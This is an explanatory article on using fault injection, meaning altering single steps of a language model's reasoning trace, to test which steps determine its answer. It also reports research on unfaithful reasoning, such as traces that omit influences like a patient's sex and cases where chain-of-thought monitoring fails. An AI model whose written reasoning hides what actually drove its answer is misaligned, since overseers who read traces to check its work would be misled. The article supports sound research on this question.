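# Fault injection for finding which steps of a language model's reasoning determine its answer

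## What is fault injection, and what does it mean for a reasoning step to carry weight?

Fault injection tests a system by corrupting part of it on purpose and observing how the output changes. Reliability engineers use it on the computers that control aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, where a natural fault may take years to appear. Researchers now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They alter one line of a model's written reasoning, let the model continue from there, and check whether the final answer changes.

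A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the text a model writes between a question and its final answer. It consists of steps, which are usually sentences or single lines of a calculation. Models tend to do better on hard problems when they write a trace first, and the trace also looks like an account of how the model reached its answer. Anyone who checks a model's work by reading its trace relies on that account being accurate. Fault injection partly tests this accuracy by checking whether the answer depends on what the steps contain.

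### Why the words need not be what produced the answer

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, choosing each by running a numerical calculation over all the text so far, including the question. A series of these calculations produces a line such as "12 x 3 = 36", which then becomes part of the input to later calculations. Those later calculations don't have to use the line, and the line may not accurately describe the calculations that produced it.

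In a small example from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers traced the internal activity of one of the company's Claude models as it added 36 and 59. They found parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had arrived at 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to find its own way of doing the arithmetic.

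A trace can also contradict itself and still end correctly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give an example in which a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle. The model writes that the longest side is 16, when it should be 13, and later adds 13 to the other two sides without mentioning the change. Following the written steps literally would give a different perimeter, so some of the computation that determined the answer is missing from the text.

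### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), gives the standard definitions. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. A fault is dormant until it causes an error, at which point it becomes active. Many errors never reach the outside of the system.

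To see whether a fault had any effect, engineers compare the run with a fault-free one, called the golden run or reference run. In *Fault Injection for Embedded Microprocessor-based Systems*, Benso, Rebaudengo and Sonza Reorda flip a single bit in a processor's registers or memory at a chosen moment, let the program finish, and compare its final state and output with those of the golden run.

The same procedure works on a piece of school arithmetic. A customer buys 12 pens at 3 pounds each and gets 6 pounds off the total. Asked for the bill, a model writes "12 x 3 = 36" as its first step and "36 - 6 = 30" as its second, and answers 30. An experimenter now changes the 36 in step one to 46, deletes everything after it, and has the model continue. The run can end in four ways:

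- The model answers 40. It has subtracted 6 from 46, following the altered step to a wrong answer. This is error propagation.
- The model answers 30 and makes no comment on the 46. This is silent bypass.
- The model answers 30 after repairing the step in writing, for instance by remarking that 12 times 3 is 36. This is self-correction.
- The model gives some other number, such as 34. The answer has changed, but no obvious arithmetic links it to the 46.

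In the engineers' terms, the fault is the replacement of 36 with 46, the error is a wrong total that the model uses in later steps, and the failure is a wrong bill. If the model never uses the 46, the fault stays dormant and the answer is still 30. If the model uses the 46 and then recovers, an error arises but disappears before it reaches the answer, which is again 30.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, sorted more than 21,000 altered runs into the first three of these outcomes. They have no separate class for wrong answers that the altered step didn't cause, and they concede that in borderline cases they can't be sure it was the cause. As a check, they counted how many of the injected words reappeared in the continuation, and found more in runs that ended in a wrong answer than in runs that bypassed the fault. This supports their view that the altered steps generally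 caused the wrong answers, but it can't confirm the cause of any particular one. The pens example is easier to judge because 40 is the answer a person would get by trusting the altered line.

### Four sets that describe an experiment

Altering one number in a model's reasoning is a single experiment. A study needs many such experiments and a way to describe what varied among them. *Fault injection for dependability validation* (Arlat, Aguera and colleagues, 1990) presents a scheme that engineers use for this, and reports experiments that injected physical faults into a prototype computer. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) describes the scheme's four sets, each of which has a counterpart in an experiment on reasoning.

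| Set | In a computer | In a reasoning experiment | In the pens example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults (F) | The corruptions to introduce, such as one flipped bit at one moment | The allowed changes to a trace, with their kind and place | 46 in place of 36 in step one |
| Activations (A) | The inputs that put the system to work while the fault is present | The questions for the model, with its instructions and settings | The question about the 12 pens |
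| Readouts (R) | The logged behaviour of the system | The continuation and final answer, or the answer's probability | The new second step and the bill |
| Measures (M) | Figures computed from the readouts of many experiments | For example, the share of altered runs in which the answer changed | The share of 100 altered runs that end in 40 |

The experimenter chooses the faults and activations, which are the inputs. The readouts and measures are the outputs. A single experiment is a point in the space F x A x R, consisting of one fault, one activation and one readout. Measures can only be derived from a series of experiments, and they hold for the faults and activations used in that series. The claim "step one matters" is likewise about the faults and activations tested, even when the person making it doesn't say so.

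Benso and Di Carlo (2011), in *The Art of Fault Injection*, further divide each fault into a model (the kind of change), a location and a time, so the number of possible faults is the product of the number of options for each. In a trace, location and time are nearly the same, because the model writes from start to finish and a step's position determines how much text comes before it. The kind of change is harder to specify than in hardware, where a stored bit has only one wrong value. The 36 could become 46, 37 or 3,600, or the whole line could become a sentence about discounts. Benso and Di Carlo also complain that researchers often choose the fault their equipment injects most easily, with little effort to find out which faults occur in practice. Researchers who study arithmetic traces may be tempted to do the same with numbers, because a short program can alter thousands of them.

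Fault injection serves a different purpose in reasoning traces than in computers. Arlat and colleagues were testing mechanisms designed to tolerate faults, so an unchanged output was a good result. They summarised these results in a coverage factor, the probability that the system handles an injected fault properly. An unchanged answer from a language model is harder to interpret. The model may have recovered from damage to a step that its answer normally depends on, or the answer may never have depended on that step.

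### Load-bearing as a claim about an intervention

A reasoning step is load-bearing if changing its content changes the answer, and decorative if changing its content has little or no effect. Both are causal claims about what would happen if someone changed the step but kept the question and the earlier text the same.

Observing unaltered traces cannot show that a step carries weight. Suppose that, over a thousand traces, a correct first step nearly always goes with a correct answer. The second step still might not depend on the first, because a model that is good at multiplication will tend to get both right for the same internal reason. To test for dependence, the experimenter has to set the first step independently of whatever would normally have produced it.

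For the pens question, write *q* for the question, *s* for the original first step and *s′* for the altered one. The effect of the fault on the original answer is then

P(answer = 30 | *q*, *s*) − P(answer = 30 | *q*, *s′*),

where each probability refers to runs that continue from the text on the right of the bar. A value near 1 means that the change to 46 almost always drives out the answer 30, and a value near 0 means that it hardly ever does. A second quantity, P(answer = 40 | *q*, *s′*), gives the share of altered runs that followed the 46.

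Researchers use the same logic when they intervene inside a model. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found that it internally represented Texas before answering Austin. When they replaced that representation with the one for California, Claude answered Sacramento. They concluded that the model was using the intermediate step. Fault injection in a trace changes the written words rather than internal representations, so it supports a conclusion about the words only.

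Whether a step is load-bearing also depends on the model and the question, as well as on the step's wording. Jia and Mu changed numbers and arithmetic signs in traces from Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small model from Google, using only questions that the model had first answered correctly. The model followed the fault to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the altered runs on grade-school word problems much like the one about the pens, and in 64.5% on a harder set of multistep arithmetic problems. The faults were of the same numerical kind in both cases, so a claim that calculation steps are load-bearing, or that they are decorative, means little without the model and the questions specified.

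### Does the text determine the answer, and does it report the computation?

The content of a trace's steps may determine the model's final answer, and the steps may also report the internal computation that led to that answer. These two properties are easy to confuse. Researchers usually call the second faithfulness, although some use that word for both. Jia and Mu state that their experiments address only the first. This restriction is sound because a trace can have either property without the other.

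A trace can be necessary for an answer and still leave out something that shaped it. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave models a difficult medical-diagnosis task. They selected cases where a model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without writing a trace, so the trace could not be justifying an answer the model already had. Then they compared how often the model was right with a given patient attribute in the case notes (p₁) and without it (p₀). The fraction (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ is a lower bound on the share of correct responses that the attribute helped produce. If a model were right half the time with the attribute and 40% of the time without it, the attribute would have helped produce at least a fifth of the correct responses.

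By this estimate, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses, and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence. Both figures assume that including an attribute does not make the model more likely to reach the right diagnosis independently of that attribute, which seems reasonable. The necessity test covers the trace as a whole, so it shows that the model had to write something before it could answer, but not which steps carried weight.

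In the opposite case, a trace describes a calculation correctly but has no influence on the answer. A capable model might settle on 30 before it writes anything about the pens, then write out both steps just as it had computed them. Changing the 36 would not change the answer, even though the original trace was accurate. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports something like this on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Researchers could decode the answer from a model's internal activity well before it appeared in the text, and cutting the trace short and forcing an answer often produced the same final choice. In tasks where the model reached its answer more gradually, the text reflected the answer as it developed. These results concern when the model reaches its answer, and do not by themselves show that the later text is a false account of how it got there.

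Barez and colleagues say a trace must meet four requirements to count as a faithful explanation. The steps must be relevant to the answer, the answer must depend on them and not on something else, the trace must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning must meet the normal standards of its subject. Altering a step tests the first requirement directly and the second in part. It cannot test the third, because an experimenter cannot alter an influence that the model never put into words. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) likewise notes that perturbing a trace may reveal that a model relies on it, but does not guarantee that the trace contains all the relevant computation.

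People also make the opposite mistake. Zaman and Srivastava, whose argument *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) takes up, object that many tests of faithfulness require a trace to mention every cue that affected the answer. A trace that omits a cue fails such a test, even if its steps contributed much to the answer.

The confusion has practical consequences. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, had a language model classify them, and found 217 whose central claims depended on the trace reflecting the model's internal computation. Showing that steps influence answers would not be enough to support those claims. Some researchers therefore study the two links with separate methods. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for example, combines corrupting single steps with analyzing the model's internal states.

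### Two differences from a circuit

The comparison with hardware breaks down in two places, and both affect how to read a result.

The first is chance. Benso and colleagues could use one golden run because they assumed a deterministic system, in which the same inputs always produce the same behaviour. Even ordinary software can violate that assumption. In *Error Propagation Analysis for Multithreaded Programs*, Winter, Chan and colleagues describe a program that splits its work among four threads, parts that run at the same time. The program may queue its tasks as 0, 1, 2, 3 in one run and in reverse order in the next. Both runs are correct, but comparing them with a single golden run would raise a false alarm.

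A language model normally picks each piece of text by a weighted random draw, so two unaltered runs on the pens question will differ in wording and may occasionally differ in the answer. A single altered run that ends in 34 is therefore very little evidence that the fault changed the answer. If 97 of 100 unaltered runs end in 30 and only 55 of 100 altered runs do, the fault has had an effect, although nobody can say which altered runs would have gone wrong anyway. An experimenter can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable piece, but then sees only one of the many continuations a user might get.

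The other difference is that the model can go back to the question. When a fault overwrites a value in a circuit, the old value is lost unless the designers stored a copy in a known place. In a trace, "12 pens at 3 pounds" is still there above the altered line, so the model can multiply 12 by 3 again at any later step.

Jia and Mu cut the trace at the fault and force the model to continue from there, partly to prevent this. They argue that asking for the answer in a fresh turn would let the model work the problem out again from the question. Their method probably makes that less likely but cannot rule it out, because the model can still see the question. Their own example of self-correction is a model that writes "wait, the problem says 3, not 7". So even if the model answers 30 in the altered run, it may have taken the 36 from step one in the reference run and redone the multiplication only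 when it saw the 46.

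## How is a fault put into a reasoning trace, and how is its effect measured?

An experiment on the pens question starts from a run in which the model correctly answered 30. The experimenter splits the reasoning trace from that run into steps, alters one step, decides what text to give the model next, and records the result.

Keeping only correct traces makes it easier to attribute a later wrong answer to the fault. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, used 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine of their models had solved. Their results therefore apply only to problems that the models can solve. They split each trace into steps at the blank lines and placed faults at the steps nearest to 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the way through. The same model then wrote eight continuations from each altered trace. They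 counted the model as robust if at least five of the eight reached the right answer, and the models met this threshold in most cases.

How a trace is split into steps matters because a single step can contain both the fault and the correct answer. If the model had written "12 x 3 = 36, so the bill is 36 - 6 = 30" as one sentence, a program that changes only the first 36 would leave the correct answer, 30, in the same step.

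### The four tests of 2023

Most current designs derive from four tests by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their numerical results are now of historical interest, because the models are several generations old. The main model had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and had been further trained as an assistant. They gave it eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 traces per question. The traces were short, averaging four sentences. After each trace, they asked the model in a new turn for the single most likely answer.

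- Early answering: they cut the trace after each sentence and asked for the answer at that point. If the answer already matches the original after one sentence of five, the other four did not change it.
- Adding mistakes: a second model rewrote one sentence so that it contained a mistake. The tested model continued from there and then gave an answer.
- Paraphrasing: a model that could not see the question reworded the opening sentences, and the tested model continued. This checks whether the exact wording carries information that a reader would miss.
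- Filler text: they replaced the whole trace with repeated dots. More text gives a model more computation before it answers, and this checks whether the extra computation helps without any content.

For early answering (cutting the trace short) and added mistakes, "Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" plots how often the answer matched the original against the position of the cut or mistake, and measures the area above the curve. An area of 0 means the answer never changed, and a larger area means the answer depended more on the trace.

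| Task | Area, early answering | Area, added mistakes | Accuracy without trace (%) | Accuracy with trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic exam) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (broad exam) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
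| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The accuracy gained from writing a trace poorly predicts how much the answer depends on it. On LogiQA the trace added one point of accuracy, yet only AQuA had larger areas. Accuracy without a trace is a better predictor, since the areas are smallest on tasks the model could already answer without one. Lanham and colleagues suggested this explanation. Paraphrasing the trace left accuracy nearly the same on almost all tasks, and filler text never raised it.

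They then compared models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. To save computing time, they used a cruder measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a trace. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model on seven of the eight tasks, and more often than every other size on six. In a separate test on sums, the answers with and without a trace matched more often for larger models and easier problems. They concluded that larger and more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks, though they had measured only how much the answer depended on the trace.

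### What later work changed

The finding on size has only partly held up. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, applied the cruder measure to three families of openly available models. They saw a similar trend in two, starting at about 1 billion parameters in one and below 7 billion in the other. They also noticed that weak models often give the same answer twice because they favour a particular letter, whatever the options say. To correct for this, they divided the agreement rate by the rate at which a model picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. Weak models then no longer scored high compared with strong ones, and the corrected measure correlated closely with accuracy (R² = 0.74, where 1 is a perfect straight-line fit). Much of the apparent decline in faithfulness may therefore reflect capable models needing a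 trace less often.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports no strong link between model size and faithfulness across 12 newer models (R² = 0.07). That figure is based on another language model's ratings, so it does not contradict a result based on whether answers changed.

Asking the same questions in different languages gives better evidence that models rely on a trace when they cannot recall an answer. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, ran updated versions of all four tests on four small models in eight languages. On knowledge questions, replacing one word of the trace with its antonym shifted the probability of 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba, which has far less training text. The comparison is less reliable because the models produced usable answers much less often in Yoruba. Still, the pattern was weaker or absent on questions that require calculation or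 logic, as one would expect if missing knowledge were the cause.

The earlier result on filler text no longer holds for large models, which can answer more accurately when given filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) placed dots between the question and the answer, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations rose from 31% to 61%. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models and found gains of up to 13 percentage points, depending on the task and the filler. If the answer stayed the same when filler replaced the trace, that used to suggest the model had never needed the trace, but the model may have needed the extra tokens even if it didn't need the words. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole trace with a single "...", which leaves the model far fewer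 tokens to use.

Early answering also works on much longer traces. *Concise-9B* (2026) describes forcing a reasoning model to answer at regular intervals during its thinking. The share of the text that came after the forced answer had stopped changing was about two thirds in traces that ended correctly and 59% in traces that ended wrong, so an answer that settles early can still be wrong.

None of these tests is reliable for judging a single trace. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compares their results with its own labels of which traces are faithful, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. Across four models and two sets of questions, adding mistakes scored between 6 and 32. Early answering scored between -15 and 39, and was worse than chance in five of the eight cases.

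### Kinds of fault

In *FACT-E*, Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026) list five kinds of fault: an operation error, a conceptual swap, a misgeneralization, reordered logic and a contradiction. They also mention leaving out a step. The table applies these to the pens question. A changed number has its own row because it is the most common fault in arithmetic. The last column gives the answer a model would reach by following the altered text.

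| Fault | Altered text | Answer if followed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 12 x 3 = 46 | 40 |
| Swapped operator | 12 + 3 = 15 | 9 |
| Swapped concept | The 6 pounds is a delivery charge | 42 |
| Misgeneralization | Large orders are always half price, so the pens cost 18 | 12 |
| Reordered logic | Take 6 from 12 first, then multiply by 3 | 18 |
| Contradiction | The pens cost 5 pounds each | 54 |
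| Deletion | (step one removed) | none |

These faults differ in how a model could detect them. It can catch a changed number, as in "12 x 3 = 46", by checking the arithmetic in that line. A swapped operator can leave a true equation, such as "12 + 3 = 15", so the model has to refer to the question to see that it is the wrong calculation. A model that corrects the changed number but follows the swapped operator may be checking the arithmetic but not whether the calculation fits the question. Deleting a line gives the model no false statement to follow, so it tests whether the model can do without that line.

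Sun and colleagues instead use faults to measure how well a model can tell sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. They have a model write a flawed continuation of a trace, then ask whether the original or the flawed one is better. The trace's score is the share of comparisons that the original wins. This doesn't test whether a fault would change the model's own answer, since a model could prefer "36" every time without using it to reach that answer.

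The method of writing the fault also affects the result. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) used fixed rules, such as swapping plus for minus and adding one to each number. Lanham and colleagues had a model write the mistakes and judged at least 80% of them plausible. If a fifth of the supposed mistakes are not mistakes, a step whose corruption always changes the answer will seem to change it only 80% of the time. Some researchers instead sample the replacement from the tested model, so that it reads like the model's own text.

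### What the model sees after the fault

Once the 46 is in place, the experimenter can demand an answer at once, let the model write on, or show it the rest of the original trace. With *q* and *s′* still standing for the question and the altered first step, and *s₂* for the original second step, "36 - 6 = 30", the three methods measure different probabilities:

- forced answer: P(30 | *q*, *s′*, answer now)
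- continuation: P(30 | *q*, *s′*), over everything the model might write next
- new turn: P(30 | *q*, *s′*, *s₂*)

A forced answer shows what the model concludes from the text so far when it can write no more reasoning. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) inserts the marker that ends the model's thinking, followed by the opening words of an answer. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) describes this method and another, which puts the unfinished reasoning into a new request with thinking switched off. With either method, no later step can correct the 46 or carry it forward. But the model also has to subtract the 6 without writing out the step, and it may get that wrong even when the first step is correct. The forced answer after the 46 therefore has to be compared with a forced answer after the original 36.

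Continuation measures the total effect of the fault, including any repair the model makes. It comes closest to showing what would have happened if the model had made the fault itself. Jia and Mu used this method. The 2023 added-mistakes test was a hybrid in which the model continued from the mistake and then answered in a new turn.

Showing the model the whole altered trace holds the later steps constant. The model reads "12 x 3 = 46" and then "36 - 6 = 30", which is inconsistent with it. This tests whether the first step affects the answer other than through the second. Often it doesn't, because the second step already states the result.

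Garcia shows how misleading this can be. Traces for school arithmetic problems usually end with a line such as "The answer is 30". When Garcia corrupted the last third of such traces, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model, fell by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first removed only the answer line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. Garcia also gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer line. Accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero in models with about 7 billion parameters, but a model with 32 billion gave the wrong answer from that line only about 1% of the time. The large drops in the small models therefore came mainly from copying the stated answer. A model may well have used a step when writing the trace and still not use it when reading the finished text.

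Lanham and colleagues recognized part of this problem, so they paraphrased only the beginning of each trace. The final sentences nearly always state the answer, and paraphrasing them would still reveal it to the model.

### Reading out the effect

Suppose that the experimenter runs 100 continuations from the original first step and 100 from the altered one, with these results:

| Final answer | After "12 x 3 = 36" | After "12 x 3 = 46" |
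|---|---|---|
| 30 | 97 | 55 |
| 40 | 1 | 38 |
| Anything else | 2 | 7 |

The simplest measure of a fault's effect is whether the answer changed. The model gave an answer other than 30 in 45 of the altered runs and 3 of the unaltered runs, so the fault raised the rate of changed answers by 42 percentage points.

A stricter measure counts only the answer that the fault predicts. Here that answer is 40, and the number of runs ending in it rises from 1 to 38, an effect of 37 points. Unrelated errors would rarely lead to exactly 40, so this is better evidence that the model used the 46. The measure works less well when there are few possible answers. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes planting a mistake that implies the opposite answer. With only two possible answers, any error that changes the answer produces the predicted one.

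A multiple-choice format can also hide a fault's effect. In an example from Lanham and colleagues, the correct answer was 7.2%, but a planted mistake led the model to calculate 6%. That was not an option, so the model chose 4.67%. Had it chosen the nearest option, 7.2%, the recorded answer would not have changed, even though the fault had carried through the whole calculation.

Measuring an answer's probability can reveal effects that are missed by checking only whether the answer changed. Suppose that a forced answer of 30 has probability 0.90 after the original step and 0.60 after the altered one. 30 is still the most likely answer, so a yes-or-no readout records no effect, even though the probability dropped by 0.30. Resck and colleagues mainly use the drop in the logarithm of the probability, here ln 0.90 - ln 0.60 = 0.41, because the plain drop can never exceed 0.20 for an answer that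 starts at 0.20. In their data, the plain and logarithmic drops ranked the runs almost identically, and both agreed fairly well with the yes-or-no readout.

The last option is to compare the two whole distributions of answers. One measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in every row. For the table above it is (0.42 + 0.37 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.42. This equals the drop in the share of 30s, because 30 is the only answer that lost runs. The two figures differ when a fault moves runs from one wrong answer to another. If a harder question gave 50 correct answers both before and after the fault, but 40 runs switched from one wrong answer to another, the drop would be 0 and the distance 0.40. The distribution is easy to obtain for a multiple-choice question. *Reasoning Theater* describes reading the probabilities of all four options from a single forced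 answer.

### Controls

These figures are hard to interpret without an unaltered rerun for comparison. The experimenter cuts the trace at the same place, leaves the 36 unchanged, and samples as many continuations as in the altered condition. The left-hand column of results above shows this control. Lanham and colleagues used a related baseline for their paraphrases, the rate at which two independent traces for the same question reach the same answer.

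A second run with a harmless paraphrase, such as "Twelve pens at 3 pounds each come to 36 pounds", checks whether the model reacts to the new content or to any interference. But Von Recum and colleagues found that paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than the six other kinds of change they tried, which included false facts and random characters. They had a model reword everything up to the chosen step, and compared 100 of the results with the originals by hand to confirm that the meaning was the same. The rewording had removed phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". About 15% of sentences in unaltered traces expressed doubt, compared with 8% in what the models wrote after a paraphrase. The short traces of 2023 may have had few such phrases, which would explain why paraphrasing did no damage then. A safer control rewords only the step under test and keeps any expression of doubt.

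Garcia also runs the model on the question alone. If the model answers 30 as often without a trace as with one, an unchanged answer in the altered runs is no evidence about how it uses the steps when it writes them.

Altering a randomly chosen step tests whether the step under study has an unusually large effect. Suppose that changing a number in step four of a ten-step trace lowers the share of correct answers by 42 percentage points. If the same kind of change in a random step lowers it by 40, the model is sensitive to wrong numbers in general, and the experiment has not shown that step four matters more than other steps. Von Recum and colleagues found that faults near the start of a trace tend to do more harm, so a random step from the first half is a fairer comparison for step four than one from the end.

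## Which steps should be corrupted, and how many runs does that take?

The pens trace has two steps, so an experimenter can test both. A model may write hundreds of steps on a competition problem, and an experimenter could corrupt each one in many ways. Engineers have far more possible faults to test, and their methods for reducing the number of experiments partly apply to traces.

### The fault space

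The fault space is the set of all places and times at which a fault could occur. In *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*, Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk draw it as a grid with processor cycles along one axis and bits of memory along the other. Each point stands for flipping one bit at one moment. A program that runs for a second at a billion cycles per second and uses a megabyte of memory has about 8.4 × 10¹⁵ points. At one second per experiment, testing them all would take about 266 million years.

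One solution is to pick N points at random, each with the same chance of selection, and run an experiment at each. If F of the experiments end in failure, the estimated coverage is 1 − F/N.

Another is def/use pruning, which uses a record of when the golden run writes each piece of memory (a "def") and when it reads it (a "use"). In a small example from Schirmeier and colleagues, the grid has 12 cycles and 9 bits, so 108 points. The program writes eight bits in cycle 4 and reads them in cycle 11. Flipping one of these bits at any time between the write and the read has the same effect, so one experiment covers all seven points for that bit. The eight bits therefore need eight experiments in total, and the other 52 points need none, because the program either overwrites the flipped bit or never reads it.

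Suppose that four of the eight end in failure. Each failure represents seven points, so coverage for the whole grid is 1 − (4 × 7)/108 = 74.1%. Because the eight groups are the same size, the simpler calculation, 1 − 4/8 = 50%, differs only because it leaves out the 52 harmless points. Some engineers do leave such points out, and Schirmeier and colleagues argue that coverage is the wrong measure for comparing two programs anyway.

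In real programs the groups also differ in size, because some values stay in memory much longer than others. For one test program, pruning reduced about 150 million points to 19,553 experiments. The program's coverage was 53.8% without weights and 87.1% with them. Across four versions of two programs, the unweighted figures were too low by 9 to 33 percentage points.

Engineers can combine sampling with pruning, but they have to draw the sample first. Suppose a grid of 100 points has a group of 90 where faults are harmless and a group of 10 where they cause failures, so the true failure rate is 10%. An engineer who prunes first and then picks groups at random will choose each group half the time and estimate a failure rate of 50%. If the engineer instead picks points at random before pruning, about one in ten will come from the small group. If 18 of 20 sampled points fall in the large group,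 the engineer needs only one experiment for those 18 but still counts all of them in the estimate.

### Units and groups in a trace

The experimenter first has to decide what counts as one site in a trace. The smallest option is a token, the word or piece of a word that a model writes at a time. Testing every token takes the most runs, and changing a single token often produces a misspelling or broken grammar instead of a plausible mistake. Testing paragraphs takes the fewest runs, but if a paragraph contains three calculations, a changed answer doesn't show which of them mattered. The usual choice is a sentence or line, but the number of sites still depends heavily on the model. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) split traces from small Qwen3 models at blank lines. They got dozens of steps, sometimes over 100, with thinking mode off, and hundreds, sometimes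 more than 1,000, with it on.

The closest equivalent to def/use pruning is to group the steps that state the same value and test one from each group. Suppose a longer trace for the pens question has ten sentences before the answer. Six repeat that there are 12 pens at 3 pounds, three mention the 6 pounds off, and one gives the product, 36. If the experimenter alters one sentence from each group and only the change to the product affects the answer, then a third of the groups affect the answer, but only a tenth of the sentences do.

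Both figures are correct. The unweighted third is the fraction of distinct values that the answer depends on, while the weighted tenth estimates how often a mistake in a randomly chosen sentence would change the answer. For hardware, the weights have a physical basis, since radiation is about equally likely to hit any bit at any moment. A language model's mistakes may not be spread evenly over its sentences. The model is probably more likely to get a multiplication wrong than to miscopy "12 pens", so an experimenter who wants to predict real failures should weight each group by how often the model makes mistakes there.

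Grouping is also less reliable in a trace. Two points in a memory group are interchangeable because the program does exactly the same thing after either fault, but two sentences that state the same value are not, because the model also has the other mentions in its context. Altering the sixth mention of the 12 pens leaves five correct mentions above it, while altering the first and deleting everything after it leaves the correct number only in the question. Testing several sentences from a few groups would show whether one sentence can represent the rest of its group.

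The experimenter cannot rule out any sentence without testing it, because the model can return to it at any later point. As in hardware fault injection, the experimenter should draw sentences at random from the whole trace and only then group them. Otherwise, values that the model mentions only once will be overrepresented.

### The number of runs

Suppose a trace has 144 sentences, and the experimenter alters each one and samples 100 continuations. That takes 14,400 runs for one question and one kind of fault. An unaltered control at every site doubles the total to 28,800, and five kinds of fault would need 72,000 altered runs. Resampling without a planted fault, as in *Thought Anchors* (2025), needs fewer runs than fault injection with these controls. It compares the answers from runs that start before and after each original sentence. The runs that start after one sentence also serve as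 the runs that start before the next, so 145 starting points are enough.

A hundred runs per condition gives only a rough estimate. For two rates p₁ and p₂, each from n runs, the 95% margin on their difference is about

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

With both rates near 50% and n = 100, the margin is 14 percentage points, so a drop in correct answers from 55% to 45% could easily be due to chance. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. In the pens example, the drop from 97% to 55% is 42 points, far more than its margin of about 10 points.

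Reliably detecting an effect as small as the 14-point margin takes more than 100 runs. If the true effect were exactly 14 points, chance would push the observed difference below the threshold in about half of all 100-run experiments. For an 80% chance of detection, the 1.96 in the formula becomes 2.80, which raises the smallest detectable effect with 100 runs to about 20 points. Du and colleagues calculate that 50 runs per condition can detect a difference of about 28 points, and that detecting a 10-point difference takes about 392. Testing 144 sentences at that rate would take 56,448 altered runs.

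Testing many sentences also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% level, 144 tests on sentences with no effect will flag about seven. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99.9%. This is a serious problem if few sentences have an effect. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if including it changes the probability of the model's original answer by more than 10 points. In traces from Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off, 1.8% of steps met this definition, which would be two or three sentences in 144, fewer than the seven false alarms.

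The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the margin in the example from 14 points to about 25. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it allows a few false alarms and limits only their expected share of the flagged sentences. The experimenter sorts the 144 p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/144, the next with 0.05 × 2/144 and so on, and finds the last one that falls under its limit. The sentence with that p-value and all those ranked before it count as findings.

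Du and colleagues tested the alternatives on simulated traces with 50 runs per step. Some traces had no effect at any step, and others had a single jump of known size. The separate tests in this comparison were for effects larger than 10 points.

| Method | Flat traces with a false alarm | Finds a 15-point jump | Finds a 20-point jump | Finds a 30-point jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test for each step | 14–25% | 18–19% | 38–42% | 81–82% |
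| Separate tests with Benjamini–Hochberg | at most 0.2% | at most 1.3% | at most 4.8% | at most 33% |
| Pooling neighbouring steps | under 0.04% | 46–54% | 73–77% | 96% |

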